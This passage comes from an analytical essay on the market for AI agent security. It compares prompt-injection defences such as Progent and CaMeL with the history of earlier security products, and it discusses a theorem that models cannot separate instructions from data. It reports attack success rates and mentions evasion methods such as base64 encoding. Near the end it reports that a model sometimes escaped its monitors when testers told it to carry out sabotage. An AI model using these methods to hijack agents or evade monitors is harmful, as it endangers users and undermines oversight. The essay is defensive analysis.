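| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

When the attacker adapted to Progent, attacks succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time. This is encouraging, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising it from Progent also made the agent less likely to follow it. They tried only one attack design, and their company builds agent security tools on the same principle as Progent. Progent also lets a language model revise its rules during a task, so attackers can still try to manipulate that model.

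Progent's drawbacks varied much more than the average suggests. In banking, it stopped nine tenths of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. For email, calendars and files, it halved the number of completed tasks and prevented no attacks, because none succeeded against this model even without protection. Across the three sets, the agent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model for each task. A company would have good reason to use such a control for payments and leave it off for an agent that only reads calendars, although attacks might succeed more easily against another model.

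A better design may interfere less with the agent's work. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL, a research system that keeps untrusted text from deciding which actions the agent takes. In its developers' own tests, an agent protected by CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected one, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Like Progent, CaMeL does not stop an attack that only aims to put a false statement into a summary. It also only partly handles tasks in which a stranger's text has to decide the action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar when an email asks for one. For these, it has to ask the user, who may approve without reading.

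These experiments measure blocked attacks and, in Progent's case, lost work. They can't show whether a control lowers a company's losses, a question that went without a good answer for decades in the older markets. But a company can measure how a control affects its agents' work without waiting for losses. If it has several similar teams, it could turn the control on for a randomly chosen half and compare how much work the teams' agents finish. Serious attacks are too rare for such a trial to measure the control's effect on them, but a few weeks would be enough to detect a drop in completed tasks as large as Progent's.

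## Where the comparison with earlier products is weak

Nobody can run a randomized trial on whole markets, so forecasts for AI agent security have to rely on what happened to earlier products. Firewalls, antivirus, SIEM, DLP and CASB are a small group of examples, and they have a lot in common.

### Five markets with the same buyers

Larger companies bought specialists in all five markets, but five markets are too few to show that they always do. If this happened in only 55 percent of security markets, it would still happen in all five markets picked at random about one time in twenty.

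The five cases aren't independent either. McAfee started in antivirus and later bought companies in DLP, SIEM and cloud brokering. Cisco bought an early firewall maker, a cloud broker and Splunk. Some of the pattern may come from the habits of a few acquirers. This makes the takeover forecast safer in the short run, because Cisco and Check Point are now buying AI security companies too, but it also means the five markets provide less evidence than five independent cases would.

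People also tend to remember the products that lasted. Suppose twenty security products boomed and ten proved useful. Someone who remembers all ten successes but only two of the failures will think 83 percent of such products prove useful, when the true figure is 50 percent.

### Reference-class forecasting

Planners who estimate a project from its own details are usually too optimistic, so reference-class forecasting starts from the record of similar projects. Collins gives the steps in *The outside view*: choose a group of similar past cases, find the distribution of their outcomes, and decide where the new case belongs in it. For example, past research found that rail projects ran 40 percent over budget on average. A planner whose own estimate is £1 billion would start from £1.4 billion and need a good reason to go lower.

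Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky outlined reference class forecasting in 1979, and Britain later made it compulsory for cost estimates of new government transport projects. *Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 articles about the method. Most of the comparisons it describes favour the method, although a study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate. *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, found that a reference class did better in private-equity decisions than a few analogies the investor already knew. Five famous security products are more like those few familiar analogies than like a reference class.

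Supporters of forecasting from past cases warn against uniqueness bias, which is dismissing the record because "our project is different". The opposite mistake is to group cases that have little in common. In the dialogue *The Outside View’s Domain*, one speaker objects that Kahneman generalised over things almost as similar as flips of one coin, while the other speaker is generalising over processes that work in completely different ways.

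The older markets are better evidence about who will own agent security products than about how well those products will work. In every earlier market, large suppliers had the customers but lacked the product, so they bought companies that made it. Whether a product stops attacks depends on its technology, and a guardrail has little in common with a packet filter.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised using more than one reference class and thinking again if they disagree. Nobody seems to have a complete list of past security product booms, but a few well-documented cases went differently from the usual five.

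### Three booms that disappointed

Network access control (NAC) checks a computer before letting it join a network, and may refuse one that lacks current antivirus or Windows updates. Large companies quickly bought early vendors. Dark Reading's *The start of NAC market consolidation* lists four such purchases between 2004 and 2007, by Cisco, Check Point, Symantec and Sophos. Investors then funded many more vendors, and Network Computing's *2008 NAC Survey* found about 20 still in the market. Even the most eager customers had taken longer than expected to get the product working.

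Most of the later vendors didn't find buyers. Lockdown Networks closed in March 2008 and blamed the economy and "slower than predicted adoption", as The Register reported. ConSentry closed the next year after raising $81 million, partly because it had counted on customers leaving Cisco or Juniper. Daly (2009), in *ConSentry*, calculated that investors had put $252 million into the NAC vendors that closed or sold themselves that year and got back about $10 million. The financial crisis made this worse. NAC survived in a simpler form, though. ISACA's *Network Access Control* described a 2016 version that ran on a single machine and needed no software on users' computers.

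Public-key infrastructure (PKI) took much longer to become useful. It relies on digital certificates, in which a trusted company confirms that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular person or website. In *Only Mostly Dead*, Berinato (2002) complained that every year since 1997 had been called the "year of PKI". He blamed vendors for failing to agree on standards and for making customers buy stockpiles of certificates before the systems worked. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish PKI company, was worth more than $13 billion at its peak in 2000. By the end of 2003 it had sold its businesses and was a shell company.

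The design had problems too. In *PKI*, Gutmann traced the standard certificate to a plan for a worldwide directory that nobody seriously built. A certificate for "John Smith" didn't establish which John Smith it belonged to, and cancelling a stolen certificate rarely worked. In one widely used program, turning on the check for cancelled certificates delayed every operation by a minute. Gutmann recommended designing certificates for one application at a time.

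One narrow use of PKI, encrypting connections to websites, eventually became widespread. In 2015 a non-profit, the Internet Security Research Group, began issuing free certificates to websites through automated software. The group (2025) reports that the encrypted share of web connections rose from below 30 percent to around 80 percent in about five years. Browsers were also starting to warn people about unencrypted sites, so the free certificates were only part of the cause. Still, the companies that had promoted PKI in the 1990s got little of the benefit.

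Enterprise rights management encrypts a document and controls who may open, print or forward it, even after it leaves the company, which DLP cannot do. Securosis' *Enterprise DRM not dead, just in suspended animation* observed that the product relied on employees to switch it on and choose the correct rights for each document they wrote, so few companies extended it beyond small groups. It also had to work with every program that opened the documents. In KMWorld's *Securing documents in the WikiLeaks era*, a Forrester analyst attributed slow sales to cost and rigidity.

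Large companies bought the vendors anyway. According to KMWorld's *E-DRM plugs ECM security gap*, the storage company EMC bought Authentica in 2006, and Oracle acquired SealedMedia's technology the same year. Check Point bought Liquid Machines in 2010. Forrester's *Enterprise Rights Management* predicted that DLP products would come to use the technology to enforce their decisions, to the annoyance of the technology's vendors. Products that set permissions for AI agents could run into the same difficulty if someone has to choose the right permissions for thousands of agents.

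### Cloud security's late winner

Cloud security developed differently again, because its biggest success came after the first takeovers. A history of the field in Workbench, a venture investor's newsletter, begins with Amazon's first cloud services in 2006. Dome9 started in 2010, Evident.io in 2013 and RedLock in 2015. Palo Alto Networks bought Evident.io and RedLock in 2018. Wiz started in 2020 and reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue within 18 months. Google completed its $32 billion purchase of Wiz on 11 March 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026).

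Evident.io and RedLock had several of Wiz's features before Wiz did, such as finding problems without installing software on every machine. Workbench thinks Wiz won partly because it was easier to install and partly because of timing. By 2020 large companies had committed to the cloud and knew what they wanted protected. Workbench argues that the defining AI security company probably doesn't exist yet, because vendors and customers still disagree about what AI security means.

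The argument suits an investor looking for new companies to fund. It also relies on Wiz, which was chosen because it succeeded, and includes little about the other companies that entered late. AI is spreading faster than the cloud did, so buyers may choose products sooner. But Wiz does show that the best opportunities can remain after a wave of takeovers.

| Added market | Prediction it weakens | Prediction it supports |
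|---|---|---|
| Network access control | Most specialists will find a buyer | Many vendors will enter and then disappear |
| Public-key infrastructure | The product will become useful within a few years, and its first sellers will profit | The useful version will do a narrower job |
| Enterprise rights management | Companies use the products that platforms absorb | Products become features |
| Cloud security | Early entrants last longest | Large companies buy the successful specialists |

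The takeover prediction has the strongest support, because larger companies bought at least some specialists in all nine markets. But the nine markets can't show how often security booms disappoint, because four were included specifically as exceptions. To measure that, someone would have to list every product category at, say, a 2005 trade show and find out what happened to each.

### Instructions and data in one channel

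Some weaknesses eventually get a proper fix, which removes much of the need for a separate product. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives SQL injection as an example. These attacks peaked around 2010 and became rare once programmers widely adopted the fix.

He thinks prompt injection may never get such a repair, because a language model has no built-in way to distinguish instructions from data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", since a stranger can get it to misuse its powers. Developers can label text by its source, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) concludes that such labels don't create a hard security boundary.

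Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers, and the word "write" gets the same list whether it comes from the developer or a stranger. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether its source was trusted. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

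½ × (1 − D)

where D measures how different the representations from the two sources are. It is 0 if they have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. If D is 0.98, even the ideal observer is wrong 1 percent of the time, and only complete separation brings the error to zero.

Pant and colleagues then show that a stranger's text enters the same computation that decides whether the model uses a tool. Third, they argue that training can't guarantee that the model will treat all versions of a request alike. An attacker can write the same request in endless ways, for example in a code such as base64 or with meaningless characters at the end, and a developer can train the model on only a finite number of them.

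The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. The overlap it relies on is obvious for single words, but a model also uses context and position, and Pant and colleagues assume rather than prove that some overlap remains once these are included. Their result doesn't apply to designs in which a separate program decides what the model may do.

If they are right, platform owners are less likely to end this market by fixing the flaw, the way the makers of database software largely did with SQL injection. Narrow controls outside the model look more promising and guardrails less so. The best reply is that antivirus became useful even though Cohen proved in 1987 that no program could detect every virus. Pant and colleagues themselves compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, in which data written to a computer's memory ends up running as code. Programmers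 needed about three decades and several layers of defence to contain buffer overflows.

### Ordinary security or a new problem

Specialists disagree about whether any of this makes agent security a new kind of problem. Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, thinks it does. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI.

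OpenAI has compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering (Fortune, 2025). Companies manage the risk of scams by limiting who can move money and checking large payments, and they can treat agents the same way. Mick McNeil, who runs the vendor Deliverance AI, said no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). A bank stays accountable if its agent fails, much as it does when an employee makes a mistake.

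David C considers prompt injection a new flaw, but his remedies would be familiar to any security manager: restricting what the system can do, enforcing the limits with ordinary code and keeping good logs. He warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

The disagreement is mostly about whether agents remain useful under those remedies. David C likes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose text it reads. An agent that summarises strangers' emails can work under this rule. But an agent that reads a supplier's invoice would have only the supplier's privileges, so it couldn't pay the invoice. To let it pay, a company has to let a stranger's text influence a privileged action, and then the old remedies cover only part of the risk. Agent security is therefore a fairly ordinary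 security problem for agents that sort and summarise, but much less so for agents that have to act on what strangers write.

### Defending someone else's model

Antivirus vendors could install their software in the Windows kernel, but guardrail vendors have to work with a closed model's inputs and outputs because only its provider can retrain it.

OpenAI trained a private model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. The Hacker News (2026) reports that one class of attack found this way succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, on a set of 1,810 attacks. With 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded 27.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent against the next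 model, GPT-6 Astra.

This strengthens the prediction that platform owners will absorb the guardrail business and weakens the case for independent filters. However, 8.5 percent is still a lot for an agent that handles payments. Training on more injection attacks can also leave agents easier to hijack, as it did in research described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026). A large collection of attacks may consist mostly of repeats of the same one.

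Willison (2026) agrees that the laboratories' training has made attacks much harder. He discusses an email agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to extract a secret, but he still advises against using agents where an injection could do irreversible damage. His caution is reasonable because, even if the attempts were independent and equally skilled, 6,000 failures would be compatible with a success rate of one in 2,000, and a determined attacker can send 2,000 emails. The best reply to the absorption prediction is therefore that companies with a lot to lose will want a second defence from someone other than the model's maker. This is a stronger argument for permission controls than for filters, since filters have fewer attacks to catch as models improve.

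### Products that age with the model

One safeguard lost most of its value in the roughly ten weeks between OpenAI's safety reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The safeguard is a written policy that tells the agent when to ask the user for approval. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, it cut harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent for Astra, because Astra had already learned to be more careful. A start-up selling something similar would have seen its product's benefit shrink from 10.8 percentage points to 0.4.

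Tests also become outdated. OpenAI dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. A vendor's excellent result from last year may therefore come from a test that is no longer difficult.

The early entrants Klepper studied survived because they had longer to grow and improve. That advantage is weaker for AI safety companies if each new AI model makes some of their work obsolete. In that case, the high prices that acquirers paid for young companies also look riskier. Large platforms would benefit because they can replace one product in a bundle without losing the customer.

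But rapid change also creates work for vendors. Antivirus companies built a subscription business on signatures that went out of date within days or weeks. New ways of connecting agents create new flaws, and Workbench counted about thirty published flaws related to the Model Context Protocol in the first sixty days of 2026. A product also stays useful longer if it doesn't depend on a particular model's weaknesses. For example, a limit on how much an agent may spend is as useful with next year's model as with this year's.

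### Faster attackers and cheaper software

AI makes attacks easier to find. The Hacker News describes a test in which GPT-Red attacked a coding agent on ten data-theft tasks it hadn't trained on. It caused leaks more often than GPT-5.5 did when OpenAI simply instructed it to attack. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private, but others can train their own attackers. A defence that relies on recognising past attacks may therefore become outdated faster than antivirus signatures did.

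AI also makes defensive software cheaper to write. A small team can build a gateway with a coding agent, and so can a large customer that would otherwise have bought one. This weakens the prediction that the number of vendors will soon fall, since newcomers need less money to enter. But products are more likely to become features of larger platforms, because a platform company can copy a start-up's product as quickly as the start-up built it.

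Cheap programming may matter less than it seems, because early firewalls were cheap to build too. The expensive part was keeping them effective and persuading cautious customers to trust them. AI can help with the upkeep, but a bank will probably still want a supplier that answers the phone at night and can pay compensation if the product fails.

### Harm to people who bought nothing

The comparison is weakest when the risk comes from the model's own behavior. There may be no outside attacker, and the developer may be both the main buyer and the maker of the monitoring tools. For example, OpenAI now monitors all use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model operates tools, with a system based on the one it uses internally. An outside vendor of such monitoring would have only a few large customers, each able to build its own, so a market with many vendors and frequent acquisitions is less likely.

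These monitors also watch something that can learn to avoid them. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes escape its internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in most tests that didn't ask it to misbehave, so the finding is evidence that it can escape monitors, not that it tries to without being told. But the finding still weakens the prediction that monitoring will steadily improve with experience, as firewalls and antivirus mostly did.

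The victims of an AI incident may have no say in whether the developer buys safety tools. Hugging Face was a victim of OpenAI's test in July 2026, but it didn't decide how OpenAI isolated or monitored the agents. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $10 million a year and prevents $4 million of harm to the developer and $20 million of harm to others. The monitoring is worth its cost overall, but the developer would lose $6 million a year by buying it. Concern for its reputation may still persuade the developer to pay. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the Hugging Face incident without any customer having to buy it, and accepted what it called a significant computing cost.

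This weakens the prediction that frightening events alone will create enough demand, and makes rules and liability more important. Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that in older markets, too, much of the cost fell on others. When a shop lost card numbers, banks and cardholders bore much of the cost. Visa responded by making security a condition of taking cards, and California required companies to tell the people whose data they had lost. Both measures shifted some of the cost back to the company that could have prevented the loss, and security vendors gained customers who previously had little reason to buy.
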